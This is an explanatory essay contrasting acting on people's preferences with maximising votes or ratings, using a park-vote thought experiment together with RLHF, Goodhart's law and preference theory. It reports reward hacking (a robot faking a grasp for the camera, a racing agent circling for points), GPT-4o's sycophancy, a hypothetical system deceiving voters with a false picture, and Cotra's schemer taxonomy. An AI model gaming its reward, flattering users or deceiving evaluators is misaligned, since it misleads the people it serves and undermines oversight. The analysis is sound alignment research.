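# Acting on People's Preferences versus Maximising Votes and Ratings

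## What is the difference between following a preference and maximising its indicator?

Developers of AI systems often train and judge those systems by how people react to them. A user clicks a thumbs up or thumbs down, a paid rater picks the better of two answers, or a resident ticks a box in a poll, and the developers take the total as a sign of what people want. A higher total usually means that people are getting more of what they want, but a system can also raise the total in ways that do people no good, and the total alone doesn't show which has happened. Employees, trustees and elected politicians faced this problem before computers existed, because the people they serve also judge them by imperfect signs, so lawyers, philosophers and political theorists have as much to say about it as engineers do.

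A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. (Economists and philosophers disagree over whether that ranking is a state of mind or only a pattern in the person's choices.) An *indicator* is something observable, such as a vote count or an average rating, that people take to show what someone prefers. A *target* is the quantity that an agent's makers build or train it to maximise.

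### A park and three systems

Suppose a city has three plans for a park on an empty lot: a woodland, a sports ground and a paved plaza. The city hands the choice to an AI system. The system first runs a trial poll, in which 1,000 residents look at a picture of each plan and approve as many as they like. It then picks one plan, prepares a leaflet presenting it, and puts it to a final vote of the same residents. The city scores the system on the number of approvals in that vote.

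The city could have bought any of three systems. The *vote-maximiser* picks the combination of plan and leaflet that it predicts will get the most approvals. The *estimator* uses the poll as evidence of which plan residents prefer, and proposes that plan. The *order-taker* treats the poll as an instruction, so it must propose whichever plan won the poll.

At first the city's architects supply all the pictures, which are accurate and which the system can't alter. In the trial poll the woodland gets 620 approvals, the sports ground 510 and the plaza 450. All three systems propose the woodland and score about 620. An official who reads only the results can't tell which system the city bought.

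Now the city lets the system draw its own pictures. The system could draw the plaza with a lake and full-grown shade trees that the plan has no money for, and 700 residents would then approve of the plaza. But if all 1,000 residents could walk through both parks as the city would actually build them, 640 would prefer the woodland. The vote-maximiser draws the lake because 700 votes is more than the woodland's 620. The estimator proposes the woodland, though it gets 80 fewer votes, because votes for a plaza with a lake are very weak evidence of what residents would think of the real one. The order-taker gains nothing from any particular poll result, so we can assume that it draws the plans accurately and follows the poll, which also leads to the woodland.

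The order-taker and the estimator act differently in a third situation. Before the trial poll, a developer who owns shops beside the lot mails the lake picture to every household, and the plaza wins the poll by 700 to 620. The order-taker proposes the plaza because residents told it to, and the vote-maximiser proposes it too. The estimator, if it knows about the mailing, discounts those votes and still proposes the woodland, or polls again with accurate pictures.

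| Source of the pictures | Vote-maximiser | Estimator | Order-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| City architects, accurate | Woodland | Woodland | Woodland |
| The system itself | Plaza, with a false lake | Woodland | Woodland |
| A developer, misleading | Plaza | Woodland | Plaza |

The estimator seems to do best here, but it does so by overruling a poll. Seven hundred residents approved the plaza, and its estimate is that they didn't really want it. That estimate is right in the invented case because the case stipulates what residents prefer. A real city would have no such stipulation to check against, and a bad estimate would both take the decision away from residents and give them a worse park. The order-taker may also produce a bad result, but it at least leaves the decision to the people who have to live next to it.

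*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws a similar distinction between systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's behaviour shows), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, or values. The order-taker follows instructions, and Gabriel illustrates the danger of this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. The estimator is harder to place because it can follow revealed preferences while the pictures are accurate, but moves to informed preferences once it discounts the votes for the lake. Gabriel notes that this move requires a "corrective lens or filter" over what people actually chose, so somebody has to decide what goes into the filter.

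The vote-maximiser has no heading on that list because nobody would propose it as an ideal, but it can arise by accident. Gabriel's example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

### How developers train a system on human ratings

Most of the large language models behind today's chatbots have been trained partly on human judgements. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to answer questions. Next, they show people pairs of answers, record which one each person thinks is better, and use those records to train a second model, the *reward model*. This model gives each answer a single number, the *reward*, which predicts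 how people would score it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To get from recorded choices to a number, developers have to assume something about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality: people mostly choose the option they value more, with some noise. For two options A and B, with values U(A) and U(B), it comes to

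P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where β measures how reliable people's choices are. At β = 0 they are tossing a coin, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time. With β = 1, an option worth one unit more than its rival wins about 73% of the time. Training runs the formula backwards. If 73% of raters pick the woodland over the plaza, the reward model learns to score the woodland about one unit higher.

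That formula has no term for the picture the raters saw. If the plaza wins comparisons because its picture shows a lake that doesn't exist, the plaza's fitted value goes up just as it would if people liked plazas. Lambert mentions research on human-computer interaction which found that the visual display of options influences people's preferences, so this problem is common and can occur even when nobody is lying.

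Developers know that the reward model is a stand-in. They commonly subtract a penalty from its score, which grows as the language model drifts away from the version they started with:

reward = reward model's score − λ × drift

The setting λ fixes how heavily drift counts. The penalty limits how hard the training can lean on errors in the reward model. It doesn't correct them, and Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward. (The general pattern, in which a measure becomes less trustworthy once someone tries to maximise it, goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

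OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports early work on the method, done jointly with DeepMind, in which a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but annoying to specify in code. Another robot provided a real counterpart to the false lake. It was supposed to learn to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators, who were judging a flat image, approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

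DeepMind (2017) describes the agent, in a single sentence, as learning to maximise the predictor's reward and to improve its behaviour "in line with the human's preferences". Maximising the reward produced the behaviour the human preferred in the backflip example, but not in the grasping hand example.

A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tried the new model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

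The episode is good evidence that the clicks diverged from OpenAI's idea of a good assistant, but weaker evidence that they diverged from users' preferences. OpenAI withdrew the model because the behaviour fell short of its own standards, and in its account it doesn't report asking users which version they would choose on reflection. In its early assessment, it also attributed the behaviour to several changes in combination, with the thumbs data as one of them.

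*Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should align AI systems to, gives a reason to expect the second gap too. People say they want factually correct answers, but when they rate a particular answer, they reward what feels right given what they already believe. The paper's remedy is to check accuracy against outside facts instead of relying on raters, for instance by scoring a system's forecasts. In the park case, that would mean comparing the leaflet with the budget before anyone votes.

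### Why good scores leave the motive open

Training a system on votes doesn't always produce a vote-maximiser, so the city can't assume it has one. Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, gives the example of a neural network that learns to recognise an invented object from examples that all share one shape and are all red. A network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape would both do perfectly in training. They would give different answers only for a blue object of the right shape or a red one of the wrong shape.

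Cotra thinks the same could happen with motives, and sorts the possible results into Saints, which try to help; Sycophants, which pursue approval; and Schemers, which behave well in training so they can pursue an unrelated goal later. The estimator is roughly a Saint. The other two park systems are both Sycophants, since Cotra uses that label both for people who will do anything to please and for people who follow the letter of their instructions. The park example separates these two because they fail in different ways, and the order-taker has no reason to deceive anyone.

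How often training produces each type is disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward strengthens some habits of computation and weakens others, and that the resulting agent will not come to value reward for its own sake. On that view, a system trained on votes might develop a taste for drawing trees because pictures with trees did well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does consider a "reward-seeking" motivation possible, meaning a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to high reward. It cautions that ascribing a motivation to an AI means modelling its inputs and outputs in a way that helps predict its decisions, and does not imply that a distinct part inside the AI corresponds to that motivation. Likewise, calling one of the park systems a "vote-maximiser" only means that it will draw the lake if allowed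 to.

### Three questions in one

Whether the park system "does what residents want" can mean three different things: whether residents get the park they want, whether the system chose that park because they want it, or whether the system acts on their behalf. People often conflate these, and an agent can meet one of these standards but not another.

When the architects draw the pictures, the vote-maximiser gives residents the woodland they want. But it chose the woodland because it would win 620 votes, and it will switch to the plaza as soon as a better picture of the plaza comes along, even if nobody's preferences have changed. You could reply that the 620 votes came from residents' preferences, so the system did respond to them indirectly. This is partly right, but how far depends on what it means to choose something because people prefer it. A system can also follow a preference and fail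 to satisfy it. Suppose the estimator chooses the woodland because residents prefer it, but the soil turns out to be poisoned. The trees die, and residents get a muddy field.

Acting on a person's preference, meaning choosing something because that person wants it, also differs from acting for that person. A café owner hears that residents want a woodland, expects it to draw crowds, and lobbies the council for it. He acts on their preference in order to sell more coffee. He doesn't act for the residents, because nobody appointed him and they can't dismiss him or order him to stop. A surveyor hired by the residents' association does act for them, because her role is to serve their interests. This is true even if she advises against the woodland they want, on the grounds that the slope won't hold the trees.

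An agent's *principal* is the person on whose behalf, and under whose control, the agent acts. Lawyers have their own tests for this relationship, but even in ordinary speech it is hard to say who the principal is in the park case, because the city set the score and can switch the system off, while residents cast the votes and get the park. If the city is the principal and asked only for votes, the vote-maximiser may have served its principal even though it deceived the residents with its false lake. If the city wanted the votes only as a guide to what residents would like, the system has failed the city too.

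Much of the research on aligning AI has concentrated on the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a widespread assumption that a system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. A system could meet that standard without choosing anything because the person wanted it, and without having any relationship with the person. They reject the assumption, partly because preferences change and conflict from one context to the next, and propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. The false lake would presumably count against the system by those standards, even if residents loved the plaza once it was built.

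## Is there a preference behind a vote?

The estimator throws out votes for a plaza with a lake on the assumption that they don't reflect what residents prefer. That makes sense only if residents have preferences separate from their votes. Some economists define a preference as a pattern in what people choose, and some survey researchers have found that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion. If a resident has no preference beyond the vote she casts, then a system that collects votes leaves out nothing about what she prefers.

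### Preference as a pattern of choice

Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory in the 1930s, hoping to explain what consumers buy without appealing to unobservable feelings of satisfaction. On the strictest version, "she prefers the woodland to the plaza" means only that she chooses the woodland when she could have had the plaza. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is surprised that the theory has survived attacks from so many philosophers, but notes that it still has considerable influence among economists and has recently won new philosophical defenders.

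In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to argue against the assumption that people's choices reveal their preferences. The police question two suspects separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a code of loyalty. An observer who infers preferences from choices alone has to conclude that each suspect prefers the longer sentence, when each wants the shorter one and is following a rule.

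*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports Sen's further argument that behaviour can only "reveal" a preference if there is some inner state for it to reveal. We then need evidence to tell whether a particular act expresses that state or serves a hidden strategy. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government and may simply think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. If the city took its park vote by a show of hands, with the developer watching, some people would raise their hands for similar reasons.

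Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks economists already rely on more than choices, whatever they say about their method. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, meaning a person's ranking of options, as she understands them, by everything she considers relevant. A resident who enjoys football but puts the woodland first for her sister's sake prefers the woodland in this sense. Her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her ranking. A resident who has heard a false rumour that the council has ruled out the woodland may tick only the sports ground, and you couldn't work out her preference from that tick without knowing about the rumour.

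Hausman also points out that elections are awkward for the strict behavioural view. A voter chooses which box to tick, but she doesn't choose who wins. If people only have preferences about the things they actually choose between, residents have no preferences about parks, only about which box to tick.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends a more flexible version of the theory. Thoma accepts a "limited mentalism", on which economists must refer to a person's beliefs to say which options the person was choosing between, but can still define preferences by what the person chooses or would choose. Hausman objects that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a state of mind, so Thoma's account still makes preferences mental.

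Votes and preferences still differ on Thoma's view, so for the park it doesn't matter much who is right. A resident's tick is a small part of a pattern of choices that also includes what she would pick from accurate pictures and what she would pick after visiting both parks. After walking through both, 640 residents would prefer the woodland. That is a fact about choices, even though nobody has made them yet, and it conflicts with the 700 ticks for the plaza, which are also choices. Thoma's one concession explains the conflict, because the people who ticked the plaza believed they were choosing a park with a lake and so didn't choose the plaza that the city would build.

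Even when residents answer honestly, their ticks carry little information. The 1,000 people who saw the accurate pictures gave 1,580 approvals, so many of them must have approved more than one plan. Someone who approved both the woodland and the plaza hasn't shown which she would rather have.

A behaviourist has a harder time explaining why the choice after a visit should count for more than the choice from the picture. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses a case of Sen's that shows the difficulty. At home, a man takes the largest apple he can get. At a dinner party, he is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and politely takes the medium one. When offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. His choices break the standard consistency rule that if you pick an option from a long menu, you should also pick it from a shorter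 menu that includes it. But he isn't confused, and a host who wanted to send him home with the apple he would most enjoy should give him the large one, though he never chose it at the party.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Likewise, the estimator can treat the 700 ticks as the error and the 640 choices as the truth only if we assume that residents care more about the park they will get than about the picture. That assumption is very safe, but it concerns what residents want, and a longer record of their choices wouldn't prove it.

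Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real states of mind. Theories of economic choice refer to a preference ranking as well as the choices it explains. In other sciences, we provisionally accept that the things our best theories refer to exist, which is why people believe in electrons. If economics is a normal science, they argue, we should accept preferences on the same terms. They add that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to find out how people lived.

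Dietrich and List acknowledge that you can resist this argument by doubting the theories, and there is some reason to doubt them, since real people often violate them. Even if the argument works and people do have states that motivate their choices, it doesn't follow that a particular resident has such a state about three park plans she saw for the first time this morning.

### Answers without opinions

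The political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence on this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers put the same policy questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The interviewers told people that they could say they had no opinion. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins.

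A change of mind doesn't explain people's changing answers to the question about power and housing well. If opinions had drifted over time, people's answers in 1956 should have predicted their answers in 1958 better than their answers in 1960, but they predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the issue and that everybody else answered more or less at random.

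Other political scientists blamed the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews and attributed most of the instability to vague questions, which would make even a person with a settled view answer inconsistently. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found that people's positions look much more stable when researchers average their answers to many questions on a theme. One answer is therefore a poor guide to a person's view, even when that view is settled.

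John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They think that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of which conflict. A question brings a few of these to mind, and the person answers by averaging them. A resident might oppose the woodland on Monday, when she thinks of her hay fever, and support it on Tuesday, when she thinks of her children. She is sincere both times, but her two answers don't come from a single ranking.

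These explanations are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same proportion of repeated answers. Suppose that 30% of residents have fixed opinions and the other 70% toss a coin. The proportion who give the same answer twice is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. Now suppose instead that every resident has a leaning, so that the considerations she thinks of favour one side 77% of the time. The proportion who give the same answer twice is 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%. Most residents in the first city have no preference for a system to act on, whereas everyone in the second has a tendency that a system could discover by asking several times.

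The standard formula for training reward models can't use single answers to tell the two cities apart either. It treats each answer as a fixed value plus noise. If fitted to the second city's answers, it would give each resident's favoured side a lead of about 1.2 units at β = 1, as though she had a settled ranking and sometimes made mistakes. On Zaller and Feldman's view, her answers vary because her reasons conflict, not because she makes mistakes.

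If answers depend on what comes to mind, the wording of a question should change them, and it does. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked a comparable sample whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg reported the results the following year. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said the country should not allow the speeches, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it mean the same thing, so changing one word moved the result by 21 percentage points. In the accurate trial poll, the woodland led the sports ground by 11 points. Even if nobody drew a lake, a 21-point wording effect on just one of the plans could reverse the order.

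A majority opposed the speeches under both wordings, so I think it's more natural to read the figures as showing a rough hostility to such speeches than as showing no opinion at all, though that hostility doesn't extend to every way of putting the question. A preference can be real but imprecise, so the estimator should trust a result that holds up under several fair wordings and treat the rest as undecided.

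In a 1972 lecture, *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu rejected three assumptions behind opinion polls: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He argued that a percentage in a newspaper combines answers that people formed in different ways and hold with very different force, often to questions that mattered more to politicians than to the people answering.

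Bourdieu was criticising the total. He accepted that people have opinions, and he thought that groups who organise around their interests have them in a perfectly good sense. But his point about questions applies directly to the park. The city asked only about a woodland, a sports ground and a plaza, so a resident who strongly prefers a clinic on the lot has no box to tick for it. Whether she ticks all three plans or none, the estimator can't detect that she wants a clinic unless she is asked a different question.

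### Votes that decide

A vote can measure people's preferences, accurately or inaccurately, but many votes also make a decision. When a country holds a binding referendum, the count settles what the law will be. If it later emerges that thousands of voters misread the ballot, the result may be regrettable, but it stands until a proper procedure overturns it. Similarly, signing a contract to buy a house is evidence that you want it, but it also commits you to buying it, even if you secretly hope the seller will pull out.

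Suppose the city's charter requires it to build the plan with the most approvals in the trial poll. The order-taker is now right to follow the poll, because the poll is the decision. The estimator would be wrong to overrule it even if its estimate were correct, just as a friend who knows your tastes perfectly has no right to cast your ballot.

Another reason for a group to settle things by vote is that it may have no overall preference to discover. Suppose 340 residents rank the woodland first, the sports ground second and the plaza third. Another 330 rank them sports ground, plaza, woodland, and the last 330 rank them plaza, woodland, sports ground. In head-to-head votes, the woodland beats the sports ground by 670 to 330, the sports ground beats the plaza by 670 to 330, and the plaza beats the woodland by 660 to 340. The city therefore has no clear ranking, even though every resident does.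 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions. Sen's 1993 paper extends that theorem to groups whose choices need not be consistent with each other, so a city can't escape the problem by giving up on consistency. It still has to build something, and a vote under agreed rules produces a decision that residents can accept as theirs.

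A decision is the voters' own only if they had a fair chance to know what they were deciding, so binding votes don't entitle a vote-maximiser to do as it likes. In February 2016, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a proposal to end a tax disadvantage for married couples. The government had told them that the disadvantage affected about 80,000 two-income couples, but the true figure turned out to be about 454,000. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in 2019.

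The court cancelled the decision and left the question open, rather than estimating how people would have voted with the right number and declaring the proposal accepted. In the park case, the equivalent response to the developer's false picture would be to poll the residents again, because discounting their votes wouldn't respect their right to decide. An agent might also shape what people want before they vote, by honest persuasion or otherwise, which raises separate problems.

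### Rankings built from reasons

Zaller and Feldman's resident has reasons before she has a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is normal, and that it undermines the habit of treating preferences as the basic facts about what a person wants. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values. A resident first judges each plan by standards she cares about, such as beauty, safety or fairness to teenagers. She then tries to weigh those judgements against each other, and chooses using whatever ranking results.

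Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a *thin* concept because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another. They point out that it can stand for a disposition to choose something, for liking it more, or for judging it better all things considered. These can differ within one person. A resident may tick the sports ground out of habit, enjoy the plaza most, and think the woodland would be best for the town. Before asking whether a system followed her preference, you would have to say which of these you meant.

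In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma reaches a similar conclusion from the opposing position. She would use "preference" only to record patterns in choice, and then ask which mental states best explain those patterns. She expects these to be partial evaluations, mostly of particular aspects of the options. On that approach, "she picks whichever park has more shade" may describe the resident's mind better than any ranking of the three parks.

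Sometimes the weighing doesn't produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. They call this a preferential gap. A standard way to tell a gap from a tie is to improve one option slightly. If a resident were exactly indifferent between the woodland and the sports ground, adding a free bench to the woodland should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has a preferential gap.

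Such cases also appear in experiments. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl on decisions under uncertainty, in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. We can't infer from this how common gaps are in choices about parks, but the share is high enough that a city shouldn't assume everyone has a complete ranking.

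A reward model gives every option a single number, so it can't represent a resident's inability to rank two plans. If the resident picks each plan half the time, the model scores them as equal, and adding a free bench to either one would make the model rank it higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each option a range of values, so that two overlapping ranges leave the comparison open. The city could then learn from such a system that some residents have no view on woodland versus sports ground, which is more useful than inventing one for them.

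Someone who can't rank every option may still have clear preferences between some of them. A resident may be unable to rank the woodland against the sports ground but clearly prefer either to a bare plaza. A system could choose between the first two by some fair method without going against her preferences, but it would go against them if it proposed the plaza.

The harder case is a resident who had no view of the parks until she opened the leaflet. If she forms her preference as she reads, the picture of the lake helps form it, and there is no earlier ranking for the leaflet to distort. But she wanted somewhere shady to sit in August, and she ticked the plaza because the picture showed full-grown trees beside the water. The plan has no money for those trees. Her tick may be the only ranking of parks she ever makes, but she made it to get shade, and the real plaza is the wrong park for that.

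## When does maximising votes give people what they want?

Any system that only counts votes will disappoint the resident who ticked the plaza because she wanted shade. But mistakes like hers don't always lead to the wrong park. If they affect all the plans alike, a system that only maximises votes will propose the same park as one that tries to work out what residents prefer.

### When the top count is the best bet

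Suppose the architects draw every picture accurately, and write a plan's vote count as

V = P + N

P is the number of residents, out of 1,000, who would approve of the park after using it for a year. N is everything else that moves the count, such as rain on polling day or ticks in the wrong box. Across all the plans the architects might draw, P follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, so about two-thirds of plans fall between 420 and 580. N is also normal, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation, 60, for every plan. It is independent of P, so good plans are no more likely than bad ones to gain votes from it.

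Nobody can see P in advance, but we can work out what to expect from V:

expected P = 500 + 0.64 × (V − 500)

The 0.64 is the share of the variation in votes that comes from real differences between plans, or 80² / (80² + 60²). If a plan beats the average by 100 votes, we should expect 64 of those votes to reflect a real difference and 36 to be luck. The woodland's 620 votes therefore give an expected P of about 577, the sports ground's 510 give 506, and the plaza's 450 give 468. Each estimate is closer to the average of 500 than the vote count is, but the order stays the same, so the vote-maximiser and the estimator both pick the woodland. There is about a 15% chance that residents would have been happier with the sports ground, but nobody could choose better from these votes.

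The vote-maximiser also does well when it has more plans to search through. The table gives averages for the plan with the most votes.

| Plans to choose from | Winner's votes | Winner's P | P of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 585 | 554 | 568 |
| 100 | 751 | 660 | 701 |
| 10,000 | 885 | 747 | 808 |

When the winning plan is chosen from 10,000, its vote count overstates its real appeal by nearly 140 votes, compared with about 30 when it is chosen from three. Residents are still much better off when more plans are searched.

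The noise doesn't have to be normal for this to work. The vote-maximiser matches the estimator whenever a higher count means a higher expected P, by the same rule for every plan. (If some counts are less reliable than others, the rule differs between plans and the top count may not be the best bet.)

### Four ways to break the link

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four forms.

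The 36 votes of luck are an example of *regressional* Goodhart. Anyone who picks a plan for its high count also picks it partly for its good luck, so the winner tends to disappoint. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the mildest form, and "collapse" seems too strong a word for it, since the 0.64 holds from the worst plan to the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest form to handle, because you can correct for it with Bayes' rule, as the formula above does.

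*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search reaches plans unlike any the city has tried. Suppose the city's old parks had between 20 and 60 trees, and within that range more trees brought both more votes and happier visitors. The system then proposes 900 trees. The picture looks green and the votes keep rising, but the finished park is so dark that nobody walks there after four o'clock. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond your data, and warns that the problem is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system gets better at searching.

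In *causal* Goodhart, the system changes something that affects the votes, rather than only choosing among existing plans. When honest architects draw the pictures, a better plan leads to a better picture, which wins votes. When the system draws the picture itself, the picture no longer depends on the plan, so the city can't learn anything about the plan from the votes. The false lake is an example. A system that could only choose from a million accurate pictures would never produce a false lake, though it might well end up with the 900 trees.

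*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone else influences the measure to serve their own aims. The developer mailed out the lake picture because he knew the city would go by the votes. If the city had chosen its parks by lottery, he would have had no reason to send it.

The system's false lake can count as causal or adversarial, depending on who you think is making the decision. If the system decides on the city's behalf, it has made a causal mistake. If the city decides and the system is only its agent, rewarded for each vote, the lake is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The distinction matters because teaching the system more about what moves votes would help it if it were making a causal mistake, but would only make an agent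 rewarded for votes better at cheating.

### What the picture leaves out

Votes can mislead even without noise or deceit if residents vote on a picture that omits things they care about. Suppose a city has a budget of 100 to divide among a park's trees, paths, drainage and lighting, and each feature is worth the square root of what the city spends on it. Only the trees and paths show up in the picture. An early draft spends 10 each on trees and paths and 40 each on drainage and lighting, which makes the park worth about 19 to residents. Moving money into trees and paths wins votes, and it also helps residents until each feature gets 25, when the park is worth its maximum of 20. Moving more money after that still wins votes but makes the park worse for residents. A vote-maximiser will spend 50 each on trees and paths and nothing on drainage or lighting, which gives residents a dark, waterlogged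 park worth about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They assume that a person's utility, a number for how good a state of the world is for her, rises with each of several attributes, which compete for limited resources. The agent's target rises with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the target must be at its minimum. If any drainage were left, the system could remove a little and use the freed resources to add another tree.

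That needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions that together make it a disaster. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall very low. When both conditions hold, maximising the target eventually pushes utility below any given level.

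Among all the possible states that meet a given acceptable level of utility, one scores highest on the target. The agent can still raise that score by taking a little more from an ignored attribute and putting it into a counted one. The highest possible score must therefore lie outside the acceptable states. In the budget example, the damage stops at 14 because the city can't spend less than zero on drainage. The damage would be greater if the system could also dig up and sell the drains that serve the neighbouring streets.

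Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score it only on the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they score.

The theorem assumes that the agent pursues a fixed target indefinitely. If the agent has to leave the ignored attributes as they are, any gain on a suitably chosen target is provably a real gain for the person. The city could arrange this by fixing the drainage and lighting budgets before the system starts work, but it would have to remember that residents care about drainage. People can also benefit if they keep updating the target to cover what matters most at the time, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources or change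 the world too much between updates.

### When one huge error wins

Very large errors almost never happen with normal noise, but other kinds of noise produce them regularly. Suppose the city scores the system on how many times people share its leaflet online, which has no upper limit. A few leaflets go viral for reasons unrelated to the plan and gain anywhere from a thousand to a million extra shares. If the system tries out 10,000 plans, the winner will be the one whose leaflet went most viral. Its expected P will be close to 500, the same as for a plan picked at random, compared with 747 when the noise was normal.

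A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that accepts any option whose score passes a threshold. They assume that the score's error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and that very high true values are much rarer than very large errors. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back towards the average across all options.

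This is because a leaflet can reach a million shares through a freak error alone, or through a slightly smaller freak error and a good plan. When the error has a heavy tail, those two errors are almost equally likely, so a good plan barely improves the odds. If the error is still independent but has a sufficiently thin tail, the expected true value instead keeps rising for as long as better options exist.

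*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. This happens because moderately high scores still partly reflect good plans, while extremely high ones come almost entirely from error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty for drifting away from the original model may not prevent this. They measure drift by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes its outputs than the original did. Suppose the original model's outputs scored above x with probability 1/x³. A new model that scores above 100,000 once in every 100 outputs raises the average by about 1,500, and its drift is about 0.29. A model that scores above 10 million once in every 10,000 outputs raises the average by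 the same amount, but its drift is only about 0.004. By exploiting rarer and larger errors, a model can get a very high average score with almost no penalty, while nearly all its outputs stay as they were. If the original scores instead had an exponential tail, with probability e^(−x) of exceeding x, either strategy would produce a drift of about 1,000, so the penalty would work.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 samples written by a language model, and also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous and nobody can search every possible string.

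Even when errors have thin tails, maximising votes can fail if the size of the errors depends on the plan. Imagine that residents judge very good and very bad plans perfectly but often misjudge middling ones, overrating them as often as they underrate them. Nearly all the highest vote counts will then go to middling plans that residents overrate. Kwa and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, where the errors are thin-tailed and average out to zero, yet extreme selection still does no better than chance. Independence is therefore a demanding assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account of Goodhart's law that doesn't assume independence.

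### Overoptimisation in the laboratory

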